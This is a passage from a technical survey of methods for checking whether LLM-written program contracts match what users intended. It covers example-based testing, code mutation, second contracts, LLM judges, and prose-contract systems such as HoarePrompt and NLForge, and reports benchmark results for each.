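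The result depends on the workflow, however. With GPT-4o, Verus verified 77.0% of files from one workflow and 73.4% from another, but only 87.4% of the first workflow's contracts passed the check for empty postconditions, compared with 99.6% of the second's. Ranking the workflows by proof rate would therefore favor the one with more empty contracts.

This check misses "r ≤ t", which is weak but not empty. It also misses a precondition such as "t < 0", which some numbers satisfy but no real order does. A single valid example would expose that precondition.

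### Trying known good and bad examples

A verifier treats a postcondition as a logical formula, which normally can't run. A compiler can turn many such formulas into ordinary code that returns true or false. Comparisons stay as they are, and a claim about every item in a list becomes a loop. In Python, the postcondition of `find` from the shop example becomes:

```
def post(a, k, r):
    if r == -1:
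        return all(x != k for x in a)
    return 0 <= r < len(a) and a[r] == k
```

A loop that checks a claim for every whole number would never end. Ye and colleagues instead test such claims on many generated values, which can refute a claim but not prove it.

A runnable contract also has to distinguish a broken precondition from a broken postcondition. In NL2Contract's Python version, each raises a different kind of error. The test skips inputs that break the precondition and counts outputs that break the postcondition as bugs.

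Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, extended Verus to compile contracts automatically and sorted the examples into four groups. Their illustration is a search like `find`, except that it must return the first position if an item occurs more than once:

| Example | The contract should | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: a = [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Accept | The precondition forbids repeated items |
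| Invalid input: a = [3, 2, 3] | Reject | The precondition doesn't require a sorted list |
| Right output: k = 24 gives −1 | Accept | The postcondition allows only items that are in the list |
| Wrong output: k = 20 gives 3 | Reject | The postcondition allows any matching position |

The last three rows use the same list as the first, except where the table gives another. The function `post` above fails the final test because it returns true for position 3, which contains 20, even though the first 20 is at position 1.

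Agarwal and colleagues collected 581 contest problems and the inputs that competitors wrote to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote contracts that passed every example for 77.8% of the problems, and the other frontier models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. These scores fell steadily as the researchers added more examples and more varied ones, and the competitors' inputs exposed mistakes that the official tests had missed. So a contract that passes a handful of examples may still be wrong.

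*Beyond Postconditions* measured how much even a large test suite can miss. When GPT-5 wrote only a postcondition, 86.6% of its postconditions held on all of the benchmark's tests, but only 13.0% still held after a tool searched for up to 60 seconds for other inputs that broke them. Most of the failures came from missing preconditions. For example, the tool tested a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number with n = 1, which has no prime factors. When GPT-5 wrote preconditions as well, 89.0% of its contracts held on the tests and 81.1% still held after the search.

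A contract needs to be tested on wrong outputs as well as right ones, because it can allow both. Daikon is an older tool that infers contracts from program runs. Misu and colleagues found that 45.6% of its accepted contracts allowed every right output but ruled out less than a quarter of the altered ones.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured which mistakes the examples catch. They took contracts that Verus had proved equivalent to the benchmark's own, changed one half of each in a known direction, and ran the examples on the 943 results:

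| Change | Caught |
|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 391 of 394 |
| Weaker precondition | 46 of 62 |
| Weaker postcondition | 334 of 415 |
| Stronger postcondition | 0 of 72 |

The figure is zero because the researchers kept a stronger postcondition only if the code still met it, and the right outputs came from code that should behave the same way, so they met it too. A postcondition that is too strong doesn't wrongly accept the present code, but it could reject a correct rewrite later.

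Some weaker preconditions went undetected because the invalid inputs also broke other clauses. One contract lost the clause N > 0, but every invalid input was still rejected because it also broke the clause requiring the list to have N items. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a solver to find inputs that break chosen clauses and satisfy all the others.

The main difficulty is finding someone who can vouch for the examples. The shop owner can easily say that a $100 order should cost $90. If the expected outputs come from running the code instead, the faulty contract passes, because the examples contain the same bug.

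### Altering the code

Another check is to make small changes to the code and run the verifier again. If a changed program behaves differently and still passes, the contract doesn't distinguish it from the original. For example, replacing t − 10 with t − 20 in `discount` doesn't violate "r ≤ t". With the precondition t > 100, the code could even make all orders of 100 or less free and still pass.

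In *Beyond Postconditions*, the altered programs were faulty solutions that an earlier version of ChatGPT wrote, with a median of 55 per problem. The search tool exposed 73.0% of them using GPT-5's contracts. For 68 of the 164 problems, at least one of GPT-5's ten contracts exposed every faulty program.

Those faulty programs differed from a solution known to be correct. Without such a solution, one has to alter the code under test instead, and the check then gives a misled contract a perfect score. For example, changing > to ≥ in `discount` fixes the bug, but the misled contract rejects the fixed program and the check counts that rejection as a success. The check can show that a contract describes the code tightly, but that doesn't help if the code is wrong.

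The check needs no labelled examples, but each altered program requires another run of the verifier. Someone may also have to review the altered programs that the verifier accepts, because some changes don't affect the result and others are consistent with any reasonable reading of the request.

### Writing a second contract

Comparing a misled contract with one that an LLM wrote from the request alone can expose the error. The LLM must not see the code, or it may copy the same bug, as in the tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues. A solver then tries to prove that the two preconditions are equivalent and that the two postconditions are too. For the misled and matching contracts of `discount`, it finds a difference at t = 100, where one requires $100 and the other $90. The owner can decide which amount is right without reading any logic.

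Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Clover*, built an early version of this check with GPT-4. Clover takes code, a contract and an English description, and tests whether all three agree. Dafny first proves that the code meets the contract. GPT-4 then reconstructs one item from another in five ways, and Clover compares each result with the original:

| GPT-4 reads | GPT-4 writes | Comparison with the original |
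|---|---|---|
| Contract | Code | Outputs on five inputs |
| Description | Code | Outputs on five inputs |
| Description | Contract | Proof of equivalence in Dafny |
| Contract | Description | GPT-4's judgement |
| Code | Description | GPT-4's judgement |

With up to ten tries per test, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook programs (87%) and none of 240 faulty variants, even though every variant passes Dafny's ordinary verification. It also found six mistakes in a published set of Dafny programs.

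In 180 of the faulty variants, the contract and the description disagree. Comparing two contracts in Dafny exposed 174 of these, while comparing two descriptions with GPT-4 exposed 74. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked information that one description left out or added. However, the Dafny comparison also rejected 7 of the 60 correct programs, mostly because GPT-4 got Dafny's syntax wrong, whereas the description comparison rejected none.

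VerusEval similarly compares each LLM-written contract with the benchmark's reference contract. In one task, a function must return the shortest list in a collection S. The LLM's contract required the result to have the right length but not to come from S. For S = {[1, 2], [3]}, it allowed [9], so the LLM's postcondition doesn't imply the reference postcondition.

The main results for the 7,081 accepted files were:

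| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Failed at least one example | 23.6% |
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 46.8% |
| Proved equivalent, among those that passed every available example | 63.2% |
| Passed the checks for emptiness, examples and equivalence | 42.3% |

The 42.3% figure probably understates the share of good contracts. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that a proof may fail because of a fault in the contract or in the prover. In VerusEval, 55.0% of the contracts with a warning had failed proofs but no counterexample showing a mistake. Two postconditions may also differ only on inputs that the preconditions exclude, which is harmless.

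The reference contract can also be wrong. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references from the 762 and judged 36 of them probably defective. One was for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, and it didn't require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted LLM contracts for that task did require it, and once the researchers added the clause to the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to the revised version. A disagreement between two contracts is therefore a reason to check both, since either could be wrong.

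Agreement between two contracts doesn't prove that either matches the request, because both can contain the same misreading. If the owner's "$100 or more" means before tax and both contracts use the after-tax total, the solver will prove them equivalent. Using a different LLM to write the second contract should make a shared misreading less likely, but it can still happen because both LLMs work from the same ambiguous sentence.

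### Letting an LLM compare prose with logic

A simpler check is to show an LLM the request and the contract and ask whether they agree. But this replaces a proof with a judgement, so the check can miss some mismatches between the request and the contract.

In VerusEval, an LLM judge scored the accepted contracts 0.93 out of 1 on average for agreement with the code, although Verus could prove fewer than half of them equivalent to their reference contracts. The judge inferred the intent from the code, so it would tend to approve a contract that repeated the code's mistakes. When it compared the contracts with the references instead, the average fell to 0.78. In Verus-SpecGym, an LLM judge missed 26% of the mistakes that the examples caught.

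In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) suspected that a judge that has just read the request "sort a list" is biased towards reading the contract as a description of sorting. They therefore had one LLM translate the contract into English without seeing the request, and another compare the translation with the request. One request was to remove the front element of an array. The contract looked plausible, but in the translation the result contained all elements except the last, and the second LLM detected the difference.

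They tested this on 362 Dafny contracts, about half of them faulty, and on theorem statements in three other languages. Dafny had accepted every faulty contract. Many of the correct ones were harmless rewrites, so a judge couldn't score well by rejecting anything that looked edited. On the Dafny contracts, the method caught 94.5% of the faulty ones and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones, an average of 93.1%. Asking the same judge a single question gave an average of 84.0%, or 88.9% when the judge was also given a list of harmless rewrites and typical mistakes. Showing the judge the contract along with its translation made the results worse in all four languages.

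Suppose that 100 of 1,000 contracts are faulty. At these rates, the method would accept about 830 contracts, including about 6 faulty ones, and wrongly flag about 75 correct ones. Two LLM calls per contract would thus reduce the share of faulty contracts from 10% to under 1%. However, the faulty contracts used to measure these rates came from deliberate changes to textbook programs, and a judge may miss more of the mistakes that LLMs make in longer contracts. An LLM judge is therefore useful for screening contracts before a person reviews them, but it can't prove that a contract matches the request.

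### Asking the person who made the request

Only the person who asked for the program knows what they meant, but most people can't read Dafny. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed a contract language that reads like English but has one fixed meaning. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up remote computers. One contract, which they call a query, is:

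```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word "remote" specifies which computer the file is on, which the English request did not. The user confirms the query, and the verifier then uses that same text. If an LLM instead translates the contract into English for the user to confirm, the user might approve a sentence that misdescribes the contract.

Astrogator translates the query and the program into a small language that describes changes to a computer, such as new files and users. It then checks that the program makes every change in the query. A hand-built knowledge base, which becomes part of the trusted base, supplies details the user may not know, such as the name of a software package on a particular operating system.

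Councilman and colleagues wrote 21 tasks and had six LLMs produce 1,260 programs, of which 334 passed their tests. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). It rejected some correct programs because the knowledge base listed only one of several valid answers.

Of the programs Astrogator accepted, 80% were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs. Most of the false acceptances came from a few tasks. One task was to copy a file from one place to another on the remote computer. None of the 60 programs did this, but Astrogator accepted 49 of them. Programs that copied the file from the controlling computer instead could pass, since the file there might have had the same contents. Such extra assumptions were behind 61 of the 70 false acceptances. Astrogator can list these assumptions for the user to reject, but the evaluation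 ignored them.

Councilman and colleagues also wrote the evaluation's queries by hand and didn't test whether users notice when a query differs from what they wanted. They expect the approach to work best in narrow fields like this one. A readable language for general programs would probably have to leave out many requirements or include low-level details.

### Taking the contract from something that already exists

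Some requests come with a program or document that settles what the code must do. If the task is to translate, speed up or tidy an existing program, the contract can be that the new code does the same as the original. Published standards and existing fuzz tests can be used in a similar way.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (2026) describes a translation of this kind, in which LLMs translated the textbook *Logical Foundations* from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean. For each of the book's 1,276 statements, a program generated a theorem that any correct translation had to satisfy. LLMs also wrote the proofs, and a separate checker confirmed that each proof was valid, proved the generated theorem and added no unsupported assumptions.

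The LLMs completed 97% of the statements without help. People solved six hard ones in about 15 hours, and the LLMs then finished the 33 that depended on them. Dividing the work into modules was essential because over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and no attempt to translate more than nine dependencies at once succeeded. The LLMs therefore received the earlier translations as finished interfaces and worked on one new statement at a time.

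People had to review only the program that generates the theorems, instead of 1,276 separate contracts. But a mistake in that program would affect all of them. The most obvious design has such a mistake, because it would require only that the original and the translation be isomorphic, meaning that each can be converted into the other and back without losing anything. In Lean, any two true statements are isomorphic, so if a compiler is correct, "1 = 1" would count as a valid translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem Labs also required the parts of the two statements to correspond.

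A contract of this kind can only be as correct as its source. If the shop's old program charges $100 for a $100 order, a faithful translation must do the same, even if that price is wrong.

### Wishes that nobody wrote down

Councilman and colleagues describe intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. No computer can test whether a program belongs to this set, because the set exists only in the user's mind. Each check above instead compares the contract with something else, such as an example, a second contract or an older program, and can find only the mistakes that comparison reveals.

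These checks can miss a requirement that the request leaves out, such as the owner not wanting discounts on gift cards. The matching contract for `discount` isn't empty, agrees with every example in the request and rejects every altered program that charges a different price. A second contract written from the same request would be equivalent to it. The owner might well approve the contract too, unless someone asks what a $100 gift card should cost.

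## Natural-language contracts checked by LLMs

Every check on a formal contract is meant to catch errors in translating the request into logic. Developers can skip this translation by leaving the contract in ordinary prose and having an LLM judge whether the code meets it. This gives up soundness, but formal verification can also accept faulty code if the contract misstates the request, so it matters how often each method does so in practice.

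### The case for prose

Some conditions are easy to state in English but awkward in logic. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Python line `x = x.split()[0]`, which splits a name at the spaces and keeps the first part. Its precondition is "x is a full name" and its postcondition is "x is a first name". The paper calls the line and its two conditions a natural Hoare triple, meaning a Hoare triple whose conditions are written in prose.

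A formal postcondition could easily require x to be the text before the first space, but it would need a definition of "first name" to express what the programmer wants. Hungarian names put the family name first, so for "Nagy Anna" the code returns "Nagy", which meets the formal condition but not the prose one. A verifier would accept the code, but a reader who knows the Hungarian name order could find the bug.

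Prose may also suit LLMs better. Li and Song (2026) reason in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* that models trained on code, documentation and ordinary text may write and interpret prose summaries more consistently than formal notation. They add that earlier attempts to have LLMs write formal specifications had limited success.

A verifier also needs a formal model of the programming language and the libraries the code uses. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes this as impractical for arbitrary repositories that mix languages and frameworks, whereas an LLM can read such code directly. Anthropic's proofs about compiled libraries avoided part of this problem by modelling the machine instead of the source language, but most covered only crashes.

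A natural-language contract can also leave a question open. A formal contract for `discount` has to use the total either before or after tax, even if the shop owner never said which. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes an industrial system designed to avoid guessing. One LLM agent turns the requirements into rules and lists conflicts, undefined cases and incomplete criteria separately. Another agent checks the code against the rules, with instructions not to accept a suggestive variable name or comment as evidence.

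The main practical objection to natural-language contracts is that they can't be executed. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an interval-merging program with the condition that the intervals should be sorted first. No program can test that sentence at runtime, and it is ambiguous about whether to sort by the start or the end of each interval. The paper recommends executable assertions at important points in the code instead.

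### How HoarePrompt works

HoarePrompt adapts a program verification method that works forwards through the code. In logic, the strongest postcondition sp(P, C) is the most precise description of the states in which code C can end if it starts in a state satisfying P. If P is "x ≥ 5" and C is "x := x + 5", then sp(P, C) is "x ≥ 10". The triple {P} C {Q} is true exactly when sp(P, C) implies Q.

HoarePrompt has an LLM write these postconditions in prose. For `discount`, which should take $10 off orders of $100 or more but tests for t > 100, the steps would go roughly like this:

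1. The LLM reads the request and writes a precondition for the whole program: "t is an order total in dollars and is not negative."
2. At the branch, it writes a precondition for each side: "t is more than 100" and "t is between 0 and 100."
3. It writes a postcondition for each side: "t is more than 100 and r is t minus 10" and "t is between 0 and 100 and r equals t."
4. It merges the two: "r is t minus 10 if t is more than 100, and otherwise r equals t."
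5. HoarePrompt inserts the merged sentence into the code as a comment and asks an LLM whether the annotated program meets the request.

When one statement follows another, the postcondition of the earlier one becomes the precondition of the later one. The descriptions are supposed to match the code, including its bugs. The LLM compares them with the request only at the end, when it has to detect differences such as "more than 100" versus "$100 or more".

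An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, so Bouras and colleagues treat each postcondition as a sample from a probability distribution, SP(Post | Pre, C). To define a correct sample, they use a map ⟦·⟧ from sentences to sets of program states. For example, ⟦x is a first name⟧ contains every state in which people would agree that x is a first name. A postcondition is exactly right if

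⟦Post⟧ = sp(⟦Pre⟧, C).

Ideally, one would train the LLM to minimise

L = −Σ log SP(Post | Pre, C),

where the sum covers the sentences that satisfy the equation above. This rewards the model for giving such sentences a high probability. Bouras and colleagues couldn't afford the training, so they wrote prompts with worked examples instead. The map represents human interpretation and no program computes it, so HoarePrompt can't use the equation to check a particular sentence.

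### Loops by three unrollings

In logic, k-induction proves a property of a loop in two parts. The base case shows that the property holds for the first k passes. The inductive step shows that whenever it holds for k passes in a row, it holds for the next one.

HoarePrompt adapts k-induction to loops, with k = 3. The LLM describes the program state after the first pass through the loop, uses that description as the starting point for the second pass, and does the same for the third. It then receives all three natural Hoare triples as examples and writes a postcondition for the entire loop. This generalisation replaces the inductive step, but it doesn't prove that later passes follow the same pattern.

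One of the paper's examples is a loop that finds the smallest difference between the first item in a list and any other item. Without unrolling, the model Qwen2.5-72B described the result as the smallest difference between neighbouring items. For the list [10, 4, 11, 3], the correct description gives 1, the difference between 10 and 11, while the mistaken one gives 6. One unrolling didn't correct the mistake, but three did. A plausible reason is that the first comparison, between 10 and 4, fits both descriptions because they are neighbours, while the second, between 10 and 11, fits only the correct one.

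### Gains with older models

HoarePrompt first appeared in 2025. Bouras and colleagues originally tested it with four open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, using 645 Python programs that people had submitted to programming contests in early 2024. About half of the programs were faulty.

The HoarePrompt paper scores verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement with the truth. HoarePrompt raised the average to 0.22, from 0.14 when the same models reasoned step by step, which the paper reports as a 61% gain. The gain came from accepting 71% of the correct programs instead of 61%. HoarePrompt also accepted 50% of the faulty programs, up from 46% with step-by-step reasoning, so its approval was weak evidence that a program worked.

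The method used about 64 times as many tokens (the units of text that LLMs process) as step-by-step reasoning, mostly because of the unrolling. Without unrolling, it used about six times as many as step-by-step reasoning and scored 0.18. Bouras and colleagues chose three passes after a trial on 140 other programs, in which three passes scored 0.26 and five scored 0.23, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

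In early trials, comments only at major points, such as after loops and branches, improved the score by 62% over step-by-step reasoning, compared with 20% for comments on every state. Among the errors, Bouras and colleagues found loops that the LLM had generalised wrongly and descriptions that left out boundary cases. Sometimes the description was right, but the LLM ignored it because the code looked like what was requested.

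### How NLForge composes prose contracts

HoarePrompt mostly follows the statements inside a program, while Li and Song's NLForge uses prose contracts between functions. NLForge checks C and C++ programs for memory leaks, integer overflows, and memory errors such as reading past the end of a buffer or using memory after freeing it. These checks are the same for every program, so they don't require working out what the user wanted.

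NLForge first extracts all the functions and builds a call graph, which records which functions call which. It then works through the graph from the bottom up, so that each function's contract is ready before it reaches the function's callers. In several passes, an LLM records what memory each function allocates, frees and initialises, and what its callers must guarantee.

The contracts are records with fixed fields, some of which contain prose. Suppose a program has these two functions:

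```
void fill(char *buf, int n) {
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) buf[i] = 'x';
}

char *make(int n) {
  char *b = malloc(n);
  fill(b, n);
  return b;
}
```

The records for `fill` and for `malloc`, the standard function that reserves memory, would look roughly like this:

```
fill
  target: buf    kind: buffer_size      size: n
  description: "buf must have room for n bytes"

  target: buf    kind: disallow_null
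  description: "buf must not be null"

malloc
  returns: heap memory    size: n    may be null: yes
```

The source code of `malloc` isn't part of the program, so the LLM writes that record from what it knows about the C library.

In the final pass, the LLM checks each function, assuming its inferred precondition holds. It goes through the body statement by statement and tracks the state. Before a call, it checks that the state satisfies the called function's precondition, and after the call, it updates the state with the postcondition. NLForge inserts both conditions as comments next to the call.

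When the LLM reaches `fill(b, n)` inside `make`, the size condition holds because `malloc` reserved n bytes. The non-null condition may fail, because `malloc` returns null when it runs out of memory. No caller of `make` can rule this out, so the LLM should report a bug. If the programmer adds a null check before the call to `fill`, `make` should pass, and its record should include a warning to callers that the result may be null.

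The LLM also decides which conditions a function passes on to its callers. If `make` received the buffer from its caller instead of reserving it, "buf must have room for n bytes" would become part of `make`'s precondition. This step is the interface check from the basic rule, with an LLM's judgement in place of the solver's proof.

When functions call each other, NLForge can't summarise every callee before its caller. Instead, it treats the functions as a group, summarises each one, and repeats the whole group whenever a summary changes, up to a fixed limit. Even if the resulting contracts agree with each other, they may still be false.

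NLForge's coverage also has gaps. C programs can store a function's address in a variable and call the function through it. In the evaluation, NLForge skipped such calls when it couldn't determine which function they would reach.

### Results on memory-safety programs

Li and Song tested NLForge on 2,786 program-checking tasks from SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. Of these, 1,266 contained a violation and 1,520 were safe. They compared the results of four LLMs with the official results of three traditional verifiers: CPAchecker, Symbiotic and UAutomizer.

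The scoring rules listed in the paper give 1 point for finding a violation and 2 for correctly declaring a program safe. A false alarm costs 16 points, declaring an unsafe program safe costs 32, and an undecided task scores 0. (Li and Song define a "positive" as a program that satisfies the property, but their scoring and discussion make sense only if it is a program that violates it.) The paper doesn't list the total points, but they follow from its counts:

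| Checker | Violations missed | False alarms | Undecided | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 0 | 0 | 247 | 3,904 |
| Symbiotic | 2 | 0 | 301 | 3,682 |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 895 | 3,162 |
| NLForge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 354 | 0 | −2,198 |
| NLForge, Qwen3.5-27B | 85 | 330 | 0 | −4,439 |
| NLForge, GPT-5.4 | 165 | 230 | 0 | −5,279 |
| NLForge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 106 | 424 | 0 | −6,824 |

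A program that answered "undecided" every time would score 0 and beat all four LLMs. The rules reflect people's expectation that a verifier should give no answer when it can't give a reliable one, but NLForge always gave an answer.

The results look better for finding bugs. Sonnet 4.6 declared 1,170 programs safe, and only 4 of them were unsafe. GPT-5.4 declared 1,455 safe, and 165 of them (11%) were unsafe. These error rates come from one set of public programs, some of which the models may have seen in training.

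Sonnet 4.6 could also be useful for tasks that a traditional verifier leaves undecided. CPAchecker left 92 tasks with violations and 155 safe tasks undecided. Sonnet 4.6 missed only 4 violations in the entire test, so it must have found at least 88 of those 92. It would also have raised false alarms on some of the 155 safe tasks. Of its 354 false alarms, 251 were on programs with linked lists and other data structures, which CPAchecker also left undecided most often.

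### Whether composition helped

Li and Song also gave three of the models each program as a whole, without any contracts. This comparison covers somewhat fewer tasks. Added up over the three models, the errors were:

| Programs | Missed, whole program | Missed, with contracts | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet (short synthetic tests) | 48 | 56 | 523 | 416 |
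| Data structures | 169 | 128 | 328 | 522 |
| Control flow | 84 | 32 | 12 | 10 |
| All | 301 | 216 | 863 | 948 |

Composition cut the missed violations by 85 and added 85 false alarms, so the total number of errors stayed at 1,164. This is still an improvement under the competition's rules, which penalize a miss twice as much as a false alarm. But it doesn't show that the models understood the programs better, since a model can also miss fewer violations by reporting violations more often.

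The control-flow programs are better evidence for composition. Many of them come from real software, such as device drivers and the OpenSSL library, and the number of missed violations fell by more than half without extra false alarms. But there are only about 100 of these tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B, a small model running on a desktop graphics card, accounted for 35 of the 52 violations that the models no longer missed.

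Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's misses on data structures rose from 26 to 65. Li and Song warn that composition can amplify mistakes in the summaries. If the LLM left "buf must not be null" out of the record for `fill`, the check of `make` would have no condition to test, and every later check would build on the result. A model that reads the whole program at least has the body of `fill` in its input.

### Asking for evidence

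Ugare and Chandra have the LLM argue in prose but require it to follow a template. In their main experiment, an agent reads two patches (changes to existing code) and decides, without running the project's tests, whether both patches would produce the same test results. The agent must write down what each patch changes, trace each test through the code, and draw a conclusion from those traces.

One example comes from Django, a web framework. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year, and one of them called `format`. Under ordinary reasoning, the LLM assumed this was Python's built-in function and concluded that the patches were equivalent. When it had to trace the call, it found that the file used a different function with the same name, which would crash when given a number. Contracts are meant to expose false assumptions like this one, about another function in the same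 file.

On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took nearly three times as many steps. On 200 patches written by an AI agent, which the LLM compared with known correct patches, accuracy rose from 87% to 93%.

The agent can still skip cases when it completes the template, although Ugare and Chandra describe the completed template as a certificate that prevents this. In their error analysis, about half of the 19 remaining errors on the difficult pairs came from the agent missing a difference between the patches, typically because it hadn't traced all the relevant code. In the other test, the agent sometimes guessed what a library function did from its name. No program checks that the traces a template requires are correct.

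*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) goes further towards formal proof. To justify a claim about a program's output, the LLM must supply a derivation in which each step names the rule of the programming language that permits it. Each step can then be checked, but this again requires a formal description of the language.

### Prose against generated formal contracts

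Wang, Chen and colleagues, who had LLMs write Frama-C contracts for contest programs, also compared this approach with HoarePrompt. They rebuilt HoarePrompt for C and ran it on 557 of their programs, 200 correct and 357 faulty. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of faulty programs rejected, so guessing would score about 0.5.

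With GPT-5.5 and no unrolling, HoarePrompt scored 0.905. It accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. The generated formal contracts scored 0.256, far worse than guessing.

The score is that low because of how Wang and colleagues counted errors. For a faulty program, they counted an error unless they had classed the formal contract as faithful to the request. Contracts that were wrong, malformed or impossible to classify all counted as errors, even when the verifier had not accepted the faulty program. The published error rate of 74% on faulty programs therefore measures how often the LLM failed to write a demonstrably faithful contract. The verifier accepted only 33 of 903 faulty programs, or 3.7%.

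If one goes by the verifier's verdict alone, as with HoarePrompt, the results for GPT-5.5 are:

| Method | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoarePrompt, no unrolling | 87.5% | 6.4% | 0.905 |
| HoarePrompt, with unrolling | 77.0% | 34.5% | 0.713 |
| Generated formal contracts | 25.2% | 3.7% | 0.608 |

The formal figures match the counts for the full set of 1,403 programs, not the 557 that HoarePrompt judged. The proportion of faulty programs is almost the same in both sets, so a rough comparison is still possible.

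HoarePrompt still has the higher balanced accuracy, but for a different reason than one would infer from the published scores. The formal method accepted a smaller share of the faulty programs, and its main weakness was rejecting three quarters of the correct ones. Because it accepted so few correct programs, 21% of the programs it accepted were faulty, compared with 12% (23 of 198) for HoarePrompt. With the two smaller or cheaper models, the faulty share was 53% and 47% for the formal contracts and 37% and 36% for HoarePrompt.

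In this experiment, a proof against an unchecked contract was weaker evidence of correct code than an LLM's opinion. This result depends on how the contracts were produced: an LLM wrote them while it could see the faulty code, and nobody compared them with the request. Contracts faithful to the request would have ruled out all 33 false acceptances, whereas HoarePrompt has no corresponding step that would rule out its 23.

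Unrolling had improved the older models' scores but made all three newer models less accurate. With GPT-5.5, it nearly quadrupled the number of tokens, to about 216,000 per program, and HoarePrompt then accepted a third of the faulty programs as correct. Bouras and colleagues had already found that too many comments made the verdicts worse, which may partly explain the drop in accuracy.

The comparison provides little evidence about composition, because 80% of the programs in the full set consist of a single function. It also doesn't show how much HoarePrompt's method contributed. Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5's verdicts from the request and the code alone, so the 0.905 may be due more to the model than to the descriptions between the statements.

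## Where natural-language contracts break the composition rule

Under the composition rule, if M1 guarantees A, and M2 guarantees G whenever A holds, then the two together guarantee G. This works only if A means the same thing in both premises, or if M1's guarantee implies M2's assumption. A solver can check this when A is a formula, because a formula has one meaning. When A is an English sentence, each module can satisfy its contract as its own author understood A, and the combined program can still violate G.

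### Counting from 0 or from 1

Suppose an LLM writes the contracts for the shop's price lookup in prose:

```
find:   returns the position of the product in the list
price:  takes a position in the list and returns the price there
```

The product numbers are again [3, 5, 9] and the prices [10, 20, 30]. One LLM session writes `find` and counts from 1, as people usually do. Another writes `price` and counts from 0, as most programming languages do.

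| Product | `find` returns | `price` reads | Result | Right price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | p[1] | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | p[2] | 30 | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | p[3] | Outside the list | 30 |

Each module passes review under its own reading of "position". `find` counts from 1, so it correctly returns 2 for product 5, the second in the list. `price` counts from 0, so it correctly returns 30, the price at position 2. The interface check also passes, because one contract supplies a position and the other requires one. For product 9 the program may crash, which would expose the error, but for products 3 and 5 it silently returns a plausible wrong price.

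The mistake is easier to see with the map ⟦·⟧ from sentences to sets of program states, which Bouras and colleagues use for HoarePrompt. They assume a single map, the "human interpretation" of a sentence. Here there are two. For the author of `find`, "r is the position of k" describes the states where a[r − 1] = k, and for the author of `price`, those where a[r] = k. The rule requires

⟦A⟧ as M1's author reads it ⊆ ⟦A⟧ as M2's author reads it.

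An interface can be safe even when its two sides read the same word differently. If the component's author takes "sorted" to mean "ascending without repeats" and the caller needs only "ascending", the caller still gets what it needs. But checking this requires knowing both readings, and the contract contains only the word "sorted".

In a formal chain, an author who counts from 1 would have to write "1 ≤ r ≤ |a| and a[r − 1] = k". Before the call to `price`, the verifier must prove 0 ≤ r < |p|, which fails for r = 3. If the price list had a spare entry at the end, that check would pass, but the proof of the whole program would still fail because the top-level contract requires the price at the product's own place in the list, and the two interior contracts guarantee the price one place later.

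Real requirements have the same problem. Slides from NASA discuss a requirement that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup when the pilot is in autopilot". It is unclear, for example, whether the pull-up must begin if the pilot switches to autopilot while the sensors are already over their limits. The slides give three interpretations, and the engineers' model of the autopilot satisfied none of them.

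Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, call a requirement ambiguous if it has two plausible readings whose programs give different outputs for at least one input. For "position", k = 5 is such an input. They distinguish four sources of ambiguity:

- **A word:** a "pattern" can be literal text or a regular expression, which is a formula for matching text.
- **Grammar:** in "sort the list and return the unique elements in it", "it" can be the sorted list or the original one.
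- **A phrase:** removing "duplicate occurrences" from [1, 2, 2, 3] can give [1, 3] or [1, 2, 3].
- **A missing detail:** "the product of the digits" may or may not include the even digits.

They rewrote 1,304 programming tasks in each of these ways and had LLMs write several programs per task. On tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, 14% of pairs of GPT-4's programs for the same task behaved differently from each other on the tests when the wording was clear, and 28% did when it was ambiguous. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the exact figures matter little now, but they show that one model's programs can differ in behaviour even when the task is clearly worded.

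Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested what happens when separate agents have to fill such gaps. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of the methods of a Python class without seeing the code that sets up its data. The instructions told one copy to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look items up by key. The merged classes passed these shares of their tests on average:

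| Description of the methods | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full prose, with examples and named data structures | 89% | 58% |
| Names and parameters only | 56% | 25% |

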